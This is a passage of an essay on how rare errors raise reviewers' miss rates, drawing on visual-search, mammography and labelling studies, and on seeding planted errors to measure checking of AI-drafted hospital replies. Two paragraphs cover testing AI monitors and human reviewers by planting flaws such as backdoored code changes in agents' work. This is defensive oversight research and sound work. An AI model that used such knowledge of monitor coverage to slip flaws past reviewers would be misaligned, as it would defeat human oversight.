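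Testing at the hospital's three levels takes less work, but still requires thousands of drafts. Collecting a hundred errors at each level would take 200 drafts at 50% prevalence, 1,000 at 10% and 5,000 at 2%. From sampling error alone, the 95% confidence interval for the predicted miss rate at 0.3% prevalence would still run from about 17% to 47%. This is only slightly narrower than the interval of 15% to 50% for a 200-draft test corrected with the flag rate, although that interval assumed the ROC slope was known.

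The planted errors have to be of the same kinds at every prevalence level, and the sound drafts have to be equally confusing. Otherwise a change in difficulty will look like an effect of prevalence. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw errors at random from one pool and rotate them, so that each error appears at different levels for different reviewers and no reviewer sees it twice.

The order of the levels matters too, because reviewers carry expectations from one level to the next. In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) therefore varied the order of blocks between observers and treated the first 50 trials of each block as practice. Fifteen novices looked for guns and knives in simulated X-ray images of luggage. They missed 15% of the targets when 6% of bags contained one, 6% when half did, and 2%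 when 94% did. The experimenters told them after each bag whether they had been right, but did not tell them the prevalence. The novices' estimates of the prevalence afterwards averaged 7%, 55% and 92%.

Fifty practice trials were evidently enough there but may not be enough for the hospital, because at 2% prevalence 50 drafts contain one error on average, and reviewers who get no feedback may not notice it.

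Telling reviewers that errors are rare while giving them many probably won't make them miss errors at the rate they would if errors really were rare. Ishibashi and colleagues describe experiments by Lau and Huang (2010), who told observers that one background colour meant a 50% chance of a target and another meant 10%. In blocks where the colours actually meant nothing, miss rates depended on the real prevalence and not on the colours. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave observers completely reliable information about the next trial, but this still could not account for the full effect of prevalence on search times. They concluded that people estimate prevalence from a fairly long history of trials, and that instructions can adjust this estimate but not override it. The hospital should therefore tell reviewers only as much about the error rate as they would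 know at work, and let them learn the rest from the items they review.

### Varying prevalence continuously

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, measured the effect at many prevalence levels in a single session. Their observers also searched simulated baggage. Prevalence fell smoothly from 100% to zero over the first 500 trials, then rose back to 100% over the next 500. The experimenters calculated error rates, thresholds and search times for every 50 trials.

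The threshold rose as targets became rarer and fell as they became more common again, while d' did not vary with prevalence. The time observers took to declare a bag safe also changed with prevalence, but the time they took to find a target did not. Observers therefore seemed to adjust by degrees to the prevailing rate, rather than switching between one way of working for common targets and another for rare ones. Such graded changes make it reasonable to fit a curve.

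From these results, Wolfe and Van Wert argued that prevalence changes how much evidence observers need before they call an object a target and how long they search before giving up. Another of their experiments helped to rule out the idea that people miss rare targets only because they get into the habit of quickly answering "no". When 98% of bags contained a target, observers raised more false alarms and their rare "no" answers became much slower, but their "yes" answers did not become faster.

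The two changes may not follow the same curve. In the luggage experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, the average time to declare a bag safe was 1.2 seconds at 6% prevalence, 1.5 seconds at 50% and 2.7 seconds at 94%. Search time changed much less between 6% and 50% than between 50% and 94%, yet z(H) changed by about 0.5 over each interval. If reviewers already read about as fast as they can at 2% prevalence, they cannot speed up much more at 0.3%, and the part of the effect that comes from faster reading would level off.

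Varying prevalence continuously has drawbacks for measuring miss rates. Observers lagged behind the changes, so the same prevalence produced different results when prevalence was falling than when it was rising. Wolfe and Van Wert estimated from this lag that observers judge prevalence from about the last four dozen trials. Prevalence is also near zero only briefly. In the 50 trials around the lowest point, each observer would see fewer than one target on average, so the design yields the least information at the prevalences that matter most to the hospital. Separate blocks are better because the experimenter can make the low-prevalence ones as long as necessary.

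### A trial of the method in mammography

Checking whether extending a line works requires tests at several prevalence levels and a natural-rate result for the same task. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration and the Medical University of South Carolina produced such a set of tests in a project called VIPER. In *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, Gallas, Chen and colleagues investigated whether laboratory studies could substitute for large clinical trials of imaging devices. Their images came from one such trial, DMIST, which had compared digital mammograms with film in 49,528 women.

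VIPER included only women with dense breasts. In DMIST, 165 of the 19,897 such women had cancer, a prevalence of 0.8%. DMIST counted cancers that pathologists confirmed within 455 days of the mammogram, so it could identify many of the cancers radiologists had missed at screening.

Gallas and colleagues built three "screening" sets with cancer prevalences of 10.6%, 26.6% and 45.6%. Most of the women without cancer in these sets had mammograms that had looked normal in DMIST. Twenty radiologists read each set, and the researchers told them roughly what its prevalence was. In the lowest-prevalence set, each radiologist read an average of 18 cancers and 154 cancer-free cases. The radiologists read every case once on film and once digitally, in sessions at least 27 days apart. For each case, they decided whether to recall the woman for more tests and then scored how likely she was to have cancer.

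As cancers became more common, the radiologists recalled more women both with and without cancer. In the digital screening sets, the hit rate rose from 68% to 72% and then 75%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 41% and then 47%. AUC stayed between 0.70 and 0.72, as one would expect if prevalence mainly changed the threshold for recall.

Two further "challenge" sets show how much the choice of sound cases matters. Nearly all the cancer-free women in them had mammograms that DMIST radiologists had wanted to follow up. At about 26% prevalence, the false-alarm rate for digital mammograms was 59% in the challenge set and 41% in the screening set. The harder sound cases thus raised the false-alarm rate by 18 percentage points, while varying prevalence across the full range of the screening sets changed it by 8 points.

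### Extending the line to 0.8%

Gallas and colleagues compared their results with DMIST but did not extrapolate to it. Their published averages are enough for a rough attempt. For digital mammograms, a line with equal weight on the three screening sets is

z(H) = 0.69 + 0.106 × ln(p/(1−p)).

At 0.8% prevalence the log-odds are −4.82, so z(H) is 0.69 − 0.51 = 0.18, which corresponds to a hit rate of 57%. The hit rate in DMIST was also 57%. The table gives the same calculation for false alarms and for film, with rough 95% intervals for the predictions.

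| | Digital: hit rate | Digital: false-alarm rate | Film: hit rate | Film: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, 10.6% | 68% | 39% | 69% | 41% |
| VIPER, 26.6% | 72% | 41% | 73% | 43% |
| VIPER, 45.6% | 75% | 47% | 77% | 45% |
| Predicted at 0.8% | 57% (35–78%) | 28% (15–46%) | 56% (33–77%) | 36% (18–57%) |
| DMIST, 0.8% | 57% | 9% | 44% | 10% |

The exact match for digital hit rates is weak evidence for the method, because the interval runs from 35% to 78% and almost any plausible result would have agreed with the prediction. The interval is so wide because the prediction magnifies measurement error. It equals 2.31 times z(H) at 10.6% prevalence, plus 0.15 times z(H) at 26.6%, minus 1.46 times z(H) at 45.6%, so any error in the lowest-prevalence measurement more than doubles. The standard error of that hit rate was 4 percentage points, and an error of this size would move the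 prediction by about 10 points.

In fact, these data do not clearly show that the digital hit rate depends on prevalence at all. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.04 to 0.25. (These intervals treat the three sets as independent. Some radiologists read more than one set, so the true intervals may be somewhat narrower.)

For film, the prediction is 12 percentage points too high. This is also within the interval, but film may be the fairer comparison. VIPER's radiologists saw the original films, whereas the digital images were processed differently than in DMIST and shown on uncalibrated monitors. However, the median VIPER radiologist had read only 100 film mammograms in the previous two years, compared with 8,000 digital ones.

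The false-alarm predictions are clearly wrong. The line predicts that radiologists would recall 28% of healthy women on digital mammograms (a specificity of 72%), but in DMIST they recalled only 9% (a specificity of 91%). Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, since 9% is well outside the interval and the gap is similar for film. The mix of cases can't explain much of it either. DMIST had slightly fewer suspicious-looking healthy women than VIPER's screening sets, but judging by the challenge sets, this would change the false-alarm rate by less than a percentage point.

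This failure suggests that the prediction for the digital hit rate was correct partly by luck, because two differences between the test and the trial happened to cancel out. If radiologists had moved along the ROC curve from the 10.6% set until they recalled only 9% of healthy women, their hit rate would have dropped to about 28% if the curve had a slope of 1, or 47% if it had a slope of 0.5. In DMIST it was 57%. So radiologists in the trial seem to have raised their threshold much further than the line predicted and also to have been better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, perhaps because they could compare each mammogram with the woman's earlier ones.

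An organisation would normally have no study like DMIST from which to learn the true hit rate, but it can count flags. Even without DMIST, knowing that radiologists in ordinary screening recalled about one woman in ten would have given VIPER's designers good reason to distrust the extended lines.

VIPER's results are a reason to measure how reviewers respond to prevalence instead of borrowing a figure from elsewhere. Its radiologists had a d' of roughly 0.8 on digital images, and between the highest and lowest prevalence they moved their threshold only about 8% of the ideal distance. The novices in the luggage experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues had a d' of 3.6 and moved theirs about 60% of the ideal distance. Using k from one group to predict the other's behaviour would give badly wrong results.

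### Raw prevalence or log-odds?

The predictions so far depend on using log-odds. The hospital could instead fit a line to prevalence itself, so that each percentage point counts the same. The choice makes only a moderate difference between 50% and 1% prevalence, but it becomes very important below 1%. A drop from 1% to 0.1% is less than one percentage point, so a line in raw prevalence predicts almost no further change in z(H). In log-odds, the same drop is 2.3 units, compared with 4.6 units between 50% and 1%, so a line in log-odds predicts a further fall in z(H) half as large as the fall between 50% and 1%.

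The experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues illustrates the problem well, because its three levels (6%, 50% and 94%) are evenly spaced on both scales. Both lines fit its average miss rates equally well, but they give very different predictions:

| Prevalence | Miss rate, line in log-odds | Miss rate, line in raw prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 15% | 15% |
| 1% | 24% | 16% |
| 0.3% | 32% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 17% |

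VIPER doesn't show which kind of line fits better either, because both pass within half a percentage point of all three digital hit rates. At 0.8% prevalence, the raw-prevalence line predicts hit rates of 66% for digital and 67% for film. Both are further from DMIST's 57% and 44% than the log-odds predictions are. This favours log-odds, but only slightly, because DMIST differed from VIPER in many other ways.

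Even with results from the lower prevalence levels, the hospital could not reliably tell whether to fit a straight line in log-odds or in raw prevalence. If its reviewers missed exactly 7%, 13% and 20% of errors at 50%, 10% and 2% prevalence, the points would lie on a straight line in log-odds and on a curve in raw prevalence. But the best straight line in raw prevalence would be off by only about 2 percentage points at each of the two lower levels, and with a hundred errors per level, the standard errors there are 3 to 4 points. The log-odds line predicts a natural miss rate of 30%, while the raw-prevalence line predicts 18%.

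In their 2026 meta-analysis, Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift grew with the gap in prevalence between two conditions, and that the relationship looked roughly linear in percentage points. The slope was −0.054 per point (95% interval −0.096 to −0.013). The minus sign means that observers needed more evidence when targets were rarer. The unit is a standardised effect size, so these numbers cannot go directly into the hospital's model. If the relationship stayed linear, the shift from 50% to 1% would be about 2.6 units, and the shift from 1% to 0.1% only about 0.05.

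But the meta-analysis has little data on prevalence below 1%. Most of its low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and the gaps between conditions ranged from 25 to 48 percentage points. Over that range, a relationship that is straight in log-odds can also look fairly straight in percentage points, especially when the experiments differ in task, observers and feedback. Caruso and colleagues call for more even sampling of prevalence levels to see whether the linear trend holds everywhere. So their result seems a poor basis for predicting that miss rates stop rising at 1%.

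### Extremely rare targets

Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, studied rarer targets using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden objects in simulated X-ray images of bags. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports that the data covered 20 million searches and 78 kinds of object. Thirty of these kinds each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them on only 27% of the occasions when they were present, compared with 92% for objects that appeared more than 1% of the time.

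This difference is large, and a straight line in raw prevalence predicts almost none over the same range. Mitroff and Biggs found that detection followed the logarithm of an object's frequency, with an adjusted R² of 0.92. The logarithm and the log-odds are practically the same at such low frequencies, so the result seems to favour log-odds strongly.

However, the game varied how common each forbidden object was, whereas the hospital would vary overall prevalence. Half of all the bags contained a forbidden object, so players always had good reason to expect one, but they had little reason to expect a particular rare object, such as a certain kind of weapon. Mitroff told Medical Xpress that the effect was therefore not a matter of overall vigilance, and suggested that players gave rare objects a low priority in their searches. Players may also have been worse at recognising objects they had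 seldom seen. Neither explanation requires the general threshold for flagging a bag to follow log-odds. Caruso and colleagues left out most experiments that mixed common and rare targets in this way, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

Mitroff and Biggs also analysed existing gameplay data rather than assigning frequencies to objects at random. If the rare objects were harder to recognise, that would explain some of the gap.

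The finding matters to the hospital mostly because errors come in different kinds. Mitroff similarly notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that about 1% of mammograms may show cancer, but any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. If 0.3% of drafts contain a serious error, perhaps only 0.02% contain a wrong dose. A test in which half the drafts have errors, and most of those errors are wrong doses, would teach reviewers to look for a kind of error they would rarely think of at work. To avoid this, the hospital should keep each kind of error's share of all errors the same at every prevalence level as in ordinary work, if it knows that share.

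### Why the curve might bend

Even if log-odds are the better scale between 50% and 1% prevalence, the line may not stay straight below 1%. One reason is that reviewers may judge prevalence from only their last 50 items, as Wolfe and Van Wert's estimate suggests. They would then have trouble telling one very low prevalence from another. About 61% of runs of 50 items contain no flaws at 1% prevalence, 86% at 0.3%, and 95% at 0.1%. Such reviewers would behave almost the same at 0.3% as at 0.1%, and the miss rate would level off. But professionals who have done a job for years presumably know that errors are rare without counting recent items, so this may apply less to them than to laboratory volunteers.

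The miss rate could also rise faster than the log-odds line predicts if reviewers decide at some point that checking isn't worth the effort, as the optimal worker in Lijo's model does. A line in log-odds through that worker's miss rates at 50%, 20% and 5% prevalence predicts a miss rate of about 40% at 0.8%, but by then the worker has stopped checking and misses everything. Real reviewers are unlikely to stop so abruptly, but the log-odds prediction is still not a worst case. Testing at a still lower prevalence might reveal such a jump, but at 0.5% it takes 20,000 drafts to include a hundred errors.

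## Measuring with sparse seeds and combining them with enriched blocks

The hospital's reviewers already read thousands of ordinary drafts. If the hospital plants a few errors among those drafts, it can measure how reviewers perform at close to the natural prevalence without setting up a huge test. It then doesn't need an ROC slope or a theory of how far thresholds move, and it has to extrapolate only slightly, if at all. It also knows where the planted errors are, so it can count the misses without anyone re-reading the drafts that reviewers passed.

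Regulators in many countries already require airports to do something similar. A system called threat image projection adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of some passengers' bags. Airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats, although some of the projected images look unrealistic (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022).

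*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this test for companies whose AI agents do much of their research. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across its agents' activity and report the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Researchers have tested the monitors this way, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has yet run or published such a test on the human reviewers.

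### Cancers planted in a working clinic

The best demonstration of sparse seeding is the experiment behind Wolfe's remark that radiologists missed the same cancers more than twice as often in ordinary screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms into the breast-screening work of a large academic hospital over nine months. Fifty showed cancer, and the other fifty came from women who showed no sign of it for at least two more years. Radiologists had found some of the cancers at the original screening and missed others, which were visible only in hindsight, after a later mammogram had revealed them.

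Fourteen breast radiologists agreed to take part and read these cases along with their usual ones. Evans and colleagues gave each case a fictitious name, birth date and number, and blocked it from official interpretation. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report, and none reported recognising one before that. The team planted cases slowly enough that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

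Nine months after the planting ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, at 50% prevalence.

| | In the clinic, about 1% | In the laboratory, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 12% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% |

The difference in miss rates was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Most of the missed cancers were not especially hard to see for someone expecting them. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one found each of the other eight. The pattern was the same when Evans and colleagues compared only the six radiologists who took part in both settings, although these six supplied just 41% of the clinic readings.

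The 30% comes from 15 misses among 50 cancers, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 18% to 45%. Each case went through the clinic once, so each radiologist saw only seven or eight of the test cases, about half of them cancers, which is far too few to estimate an individual miss rate. Evans and colleagues could not control which radiologist read which case, so they treated the whole practice as one observer. Besides prevalence, the two settings differed in their stakes, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew that no patient depended on their readings.

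Evans and colleagues considered the ideal experiment but rejected it as impossible. Radiologists would have noticed at once that something was odd if prevalence in the clinic had risen even to 10%, and a laboratory test near 1% would have required them to read thousands of extra normal mammograms. Sparse seeding avoids this extra reading because the clinic has to read its normal mammograms anyway.

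### How much ordinary work the seeds need

Planted errors raise prevalence, so the hospital has to dilute them. Suppose it plants S errors among N ordinary drafts, of which a share p already contain errors. The prevalence that reviewers experience is

(S + Np) / (N + S).

To keep this at or below some limit p', the hospital needs

N = S(1 − p') / (p' − p).

With 50 seeds, a natural prevalence of 0.3% and a limit of 1%, N is 50 × 0.99 / 0.007, or about 7,100 drafts. That is one seed in roughly every 140 drafts. (The same calculation implies that the clinic in the mammography experiment read about 7,000 ordinary mammograms in its nine months.)

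The table shows the cost at each limit. Its last column uses the earlier log-odds line, which goes from a miss rate of 7% at 50% prevalence to 30% at 0.3% prevalence.

| Prevalence with seeds | Ordinary drafts for 50 seeds | Share of all errors that are planted | Miss rate on the seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 49,800 | 25% | 28% |
| 0.6% | 16,600 | 50% | 26% |
| 1% | 7,100 | 70% | 23% |
| 2% | 2,900 | 85% | 20% |
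| 5% | 1,000 | 94% | 16% |

At a limit of 0.6%, the hospital needs about as many drafts as it would need to collect 50 natural errors, so seeds save it the work of finding those errors but don't save time. At 1%, the job takes less than half as long, but the measured rate is 6 or 7 percentage points too low if the log-odds line holds.

Evans and colleagues thought the rise from 0.3% to 1% unlikely to matter. They may be right, especially if experienced professionals rely on years of work to judge how rare cancer is. If the log-odds line held for their radiologists, though, the miss rate at 0.3% would be about 36% rather than 30%. An organisation with both kinds of data can make this last adjustment itself. With results at 50% and 1%, the estimate at 0.3% is

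z(H at 0.3%) = 1.26 × z(H at 1%) − 0.26 × z(H at 50%).

So an error in the sparse measurement grows by about a quarter, whereas extending VIPER's line from 10.6% to 0.8% more than doubled the error in its lowest point. A wrong adjustment also distorts the estimate less, because most of the drop in prevalence lies within the observed range.

Sampling error is usually the bigger worry. With 50 seeds and a miss rate near 30%, the standard error is 6.5 points. To narrow the 95% interval to plus or minus 10 points, the hospital would need 81 seeds and about 11,500 drafts, which would take three months at 1,000 drafts a week. For plus or minus 5 points, it would need 323 seeds and about 46,000 drafts, which would take most of a year. Reviewers do hardly any extra reading, so the main drawback is the delay, during which the AI system that writes the drafts may change.

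The delay can be prohibitive where people review few cases. Pistillo and colleagues report that staff at Anthropic manually review about 50 trajectories (records of what an AI agent did in a task) a week. At that pace, 7,100 reviews would take two years and nine months. But automated filtering selects these 50 from about 100,000 weekly flags, so real problems may be much more common among them than among drafts in a hospital. If 5% of the reviewed trajectories contained a real problem and the company let seeds raise that share to 10%, it would need 900 ordinary reviews for 50 seeds, which would take 18 weeks.

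Where the company plants the flaws also affects what it can measure. The end-to-end rate that Pistillo and colleagues propose is the right measure of the whole system, but it doesn't show how well the reviewers perform on their own. If the monitors escalated 60% of planted flaws and reviewers caught 70% of those, the company would catch 42%, the same share as if the monitors escalated 42% and the reviewers caught all of them. To measure its reviewers separately, the company would have to put flaws directly into their queue.

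The hospital should place seeds at random, because a cluster would briefly make errors common and reviewers might notice a regular pattern. Whenever a reviewer passes a planted error, the hospital has to intercept the reply before it reaches a patient. It should also consider what reviewers learn when they flag a seed. At the 1% limit, seven in ten errors in the stream are planted, so if the system reveals each seed as soon as a reviewer flags it, reviewers will soon discover that most of the serious errors they catch are tests. This hardly mattered in the mammography experiment, since each radiologist caught only two or three planted cancers in nine months.

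### Using sparse seeds to correct an enriched test

Fifty seeds can give an overall miss rate, but the hospital probably also wants to know which errors its reviewers miss and which reviewers need help. An enriched test can supply enough errors for that, but at the wrong prevalence. In a combined design, the hospital uses both methods, with the sparse seeds showing how far off the enriched results are.

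The key quantity is the shift in the hit rate on the z-score scale:

δ = z(H_enriched) − z(H_natural).

The hospital estimates δ from all its errors and all its reviewers together. It then subtracts the same δ from each separate enriched result. For errors of kind k,

z(H_natural,k) = z(H_enriched,k) − δ.

It can do the same for each reviewer. The subtraction must use the z-score scale because subtracting the same number of percentage points from the miss rates of a reviewer who misses 1% and one who misses 40% makes no sense.

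Suppose ten reviewers each take the 200-draft test, which contains 100 errors, ten of each of ten kinds. Together they miss 70 of 1,000 errors, or 7% as before. In ordinary work they receive 50 sparse seeds, five of each kind, and miss 15, or 30%. Ignoring the remaining step from 1% to 0.3%, δ = z(0.93) − z(0.70) ≈ 1.48 − 0.52 ≈ 0.95.

The standard error of a z-score from n errors is approximately

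SE = √(H(1−H)/n) / φ(z(H)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. This gives 0.06 for the enriched test and 0.19 for the sparse seeds. The standard error of δ is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.20, and nearly all of it comes from the 50 seeds. (Treating the 1,000 enriched judgements as independent is a little generous, since ten reviewers read the same drafts.)

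Each kind of error has 100 enriched judgements. The table gives three of them.

| Kind of error | Missed in the enriched test | Corrected miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 of 100 | 14% | 4–34% |
| Average | 7 of 100 | 30% | 14–50% |
| Hard | 15 of 100 | 47% | 28–66% |

For the hard errors, z(0.85) is 1.04, and subtracting 0.95 leaves 0.08, which corresponds to a hit rate of 53%. The standard error is √(0.15² + 0.20²), or 0.25, where 0.15 comes from the 100 enriched judgements on this kind of error and 0.20 from δ.

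These intervals are wide, but they would be wider with the sparse seeds alone. The hospital would then have only five hard errors, and if reviewers missed two of them, the 95% interval would run from 5% to 85%.

The corrected rates also share any error in δ. If δ is too small, all ten rates are too low. So the hospital can trust the ranking of the rates more than their levels, and here it can be quite sure that reviewers miss hard errors more often than easy ones. That may be enough to decide what to cover in training.

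The combined design does almost nothing for the overall rate. Correcting the overall enriched result gives

z(H_enriched) − δ = z(H_enriched) − [z(H_enriched) − z(H_natural)] = z(H_natural),

and the enriched test has dropped out. The estimate is 30%, with the same interval as from the 50 seeds alone. The hospital could run ten times as many enriched drafts without narrowing it. The exception is a set of seeds whose mix of errors differs from the natural one. The corrected rates by kind then let the hospital reweight them, provided it knows the natural mix.

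Estimating the overall rate more precisely requires more seeds, but they can be planted at different hospitals or in different months. If four hospitals with similar reviewers each plant 50 seeds and δ is the same at all of them, the standard error of the shared δ falls to about 0.10. If δ is also stable over time, a hospital can measure it once and rely on short enriched tests afterwards. If a later test showed 10% misses, for example, the corrected rate would be 37%. Reusing δ in this way is probably the most attractive use of the design, but it assumes that δ stays the same when the reviewers, the drafts or the test change.

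False alarms take much less work to measure than misses. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that a test with 100 flawed and 100 clean cases estimates d' with a standard error of about 0.25, for a reviewer who catches half the errors and flags 5% of clean cases. With 400 clean cases the standard error falls to 0.16, because at such a low false-alarm rate most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases. In sparse seeding, the hospital already has thousands of ordinary drafts, nearly all of them sound, so it can measure the false-alarm rate very accurately with no extra work, and the small number of seeds limits the precision of the other estimates. Gan and Gan also warn that planted errors measure detection only of the kinds planted, so a combined design can give a precise-looking rate for each of ten kinds and still leave out an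 eleventh that nobody thought to plant.

Reviewers differ, so averaging their rates before converting to z-scores gives a slightly wrong δ, as with the flag-rate correction. A probit regression avoids most of this problem because it fits z(H) directly. It would have one term for each reviewer, one for each kind of error, and a single term, δ, for whether the error appeared in the enriched test or in ordinary work.

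### When the shift differs between kinds of error

The combined estimate can be far off if rarity affects how often doctors catch some errors more than others. Suppose half of all errors are visible in the draft itself, such as a reply addressed to the wrong person, and half can be found only by opening the patient's record. Doctors might check the record every time in a test, but in ordinary work, where errors are rare, they might skip it when a draft looks fine.

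Suppose δ is 0.5 for errors in the text and 1.4 for errors that need the record, and reviewers miss 7% of each in the enriched test. In ordinary work they then miss 16% of the first group and 47% of the second. The sparse seeds would correctly give an overall miss rate of about 32%, but with a single δ the hospital would report 32% for both groups and overlook the main weakness in its checking.

δ can differ between kinds of error even if only the threshold moves, because kinds whose evidence varies widely have a lower ROC slope and therefore a smaller δ.

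With 50 seeds split evenly between the two groups, a difference this large would reach statistical significance about two times in three. With five seeds for each of ten kinds, the hospital would have practically no chance of noticing the difference. It therefore makes sense to choose two or three broad groups in advance, based on how reviewers would find the errors, and to plant enough seeds in each to estimate a separate δ.

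Evans and colleagues looked for such differences among their cancers and saw no sign that the effect was confined to particular types or sizes of lesion. However, of the seven cancers that the clinic missed and all six laboratory readers found, the researchers had rated six as difficult (4 or 5 on their scale), compared with three of the other eight missed cancers. With only 15 missed cancers, this difference could easily be chance, but the numbers are also too small to support a common δ.

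Sparse seeds can also distort the frequency of particular errors. If wrong doses occur in only 0.02% of drafts and the hospital plants five among 7,100 drafts, their frequency rises more than fourfold, to about 0.09%, while overall prevalence triples. Planting equal numbers of each kind of error makes it easier to estimate miss rates by kind, but it inflates the frequency of the rarest kinds most. This matters because players of the Airport Scanner game were much better at finding objects that appeared more often.

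### Enriched blocks can change ordinary work

The combined design assumes that the enriched test doesn't change how reviewers do their ordinary work, which is doubtful if they receive feedback during the test. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage. After 300 training trials, the volunteers faced 1,000 trials at 2% prevalence without feedback. The experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 trials among these, at 50% prevalence and with feedback. The volunteers did equally well at both prevalence levels, with no rise in misses when targets were rare. They had apparently carried their low threshold for reporting a target from the bursts into the rest of the work, where they also raised more false alarms. Later studies of cytologists and newly trained baggage screeners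 found a similar carry-over.

This helps anyone trying to reduce misses, but it can mislead anyone trying to measure the effect of rarity. If the hospital alternated such bursts with ordinary work, its sparse seeds would correctly show few misses, the estimate of δ would be near zero, and the hospital might conclude that rarity does not affect its reviewers. Once the bursts stopped, the misses could return.

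It is unclear how long the carry-over lasts. Chen and Howe cite research suggesting that bursts wear off within a few dozen trials. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a longer-lasting effect. He used DiagnosUs, a phone app on which people compete to label medical images, and asked 803 participants to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each block had 80 images, 20% or 50% of them melanomas, and either gave feedback after each answer or did not. Participants could complete up to four blocks a day for six days, which gave 2,080 usable pairs of consecutive blocks.

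A 20% block with feedback made people more reluctant to report melanoma in the next block, and a 50% block with feedback made them more willing. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next one. Discriminability barely changed. The carry-over was as strong in the last 40 images of the second block as in the first 40. It also showed no sign of fading as the time between blocks increased, even when Wolfe looked only at pairs more than two hours apart. He compares the effect to education, since people had learned how to respond and did not forget within hours.

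The effects were modest, and both blocks used the same task in the same app. Nobody knows whether an enriched test on a Monday would change how a doctor reads ordinary drafts for the rest of the week. But a hospital can largely avoid the problem by collecting its sparse results before anyone takes the enriched test, as Evans and colleagues did. If it has to repeat the cycle, it can withhold feedback during the enriched blocks, leave a long gap after them, and check whether misses on sparse seeds are less common soon after a test than later.

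Performance also drifts within an enriched session, so even the enriched miss rate changes over time. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six radiology studies in which 41% to 76% of cases were abnormal. They combined the results of two similar studies.

| Reading session | Change in hit rate over the session | Change in false-alarm rate |
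|---|---|---|
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 points | −3 (not significant) |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 | −5 (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 (not significant) | −27 |
| 50 mammograms | −7 (not significant) | −7 (not significant) |
| 27 mammograms | +15 | −8 |

Readers also got faster in every study that recorded times, by 9% to 23% over the session. The steep drop on CT scans may be an extreme case, since those readers had limited time for each of 100 multi-image scans. None of the six studies was designed to measure drift, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. Still, hit rates rose in the shortest session and fell in some of the long ones, so the direction of the drift seems to depend on session length.

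If every enriched test has the same length and format, a constant drift does little harm, because δ absorbs it. If the format changes, δ may no longer give the right correction. Suppose the hospital's reviewers miss 4% of errors in the first half of the 200-draft test and 10% in the second, for an average of 7%. The hospital calculates δ from the full test and later switches to a 100-draft version. Reviewers now miss 4%, the corrected rate is 21%, and checking appears to have improved from 30% although only the test's length has changed. The hospital should also shuffle the order of the errors for each reviewer. In the bone X-ray study, all readers saw 30 easier cases before 30 harder ones, and with that order, fatigue can be mistaken for a difference between kinds of error.

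An organisation could plant large numbers of errors in live work all the time instead of running a separate test. Chen and Howe tried this in a laboratory version of breast screening. In the standard procedure, two observers independently searched each image for a target that appeared in 4% of them, and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, only one observer searched each image, and the time saved went on extra "catch" images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence to 44%. The experimenters told observers about the catch images and gave feedback only on those. When an observer reported a target in a real image, up to two reviewers checked it.

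The targets in the second experiment were fuzzy discs that resembled tumours. Observers with catch images probably found somewhat more targets, but their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d' stayed roughly the same. Chen and Howe concluded that screening services could not accept so many false alarms and advised against a clinical trial. The procedures differed in how many people read each image as well as in prevalence, and the observers were mostly students, so the size of the increase may not carry over to doctors. But the experiment shows how heavy seeding can change the work it is supposed to measure. The miss rate on catch images would apply to a service that keeps using them, but would be too low for one that does not.

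### Labellers who get feedback on some of their items

Companies that label data face this problem because they commonly mix items with known answers into the work to train and score their annotators. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested how the prevalence of targets among these scored items affects judgments of the rest. On DiagnosUs, 290 participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, a cancerous type. Two-thirds of the images were unscored and always contained 20% blasts. The other third were scored, came with feedback and determined who won prize money. Blasts made up 20% of the scored images for about half the participants and 50% for the rest. Within each group, some answered yes or no and others gave a probability.

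When blasts made up 20% of the scored images, individual participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unscored images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When blasts made up half of the scored images, participants missed fewer blasts among the same unscored images and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error were much closer to balance. Participants saw scored and unscored images in random order and presumably used one threshold for both.

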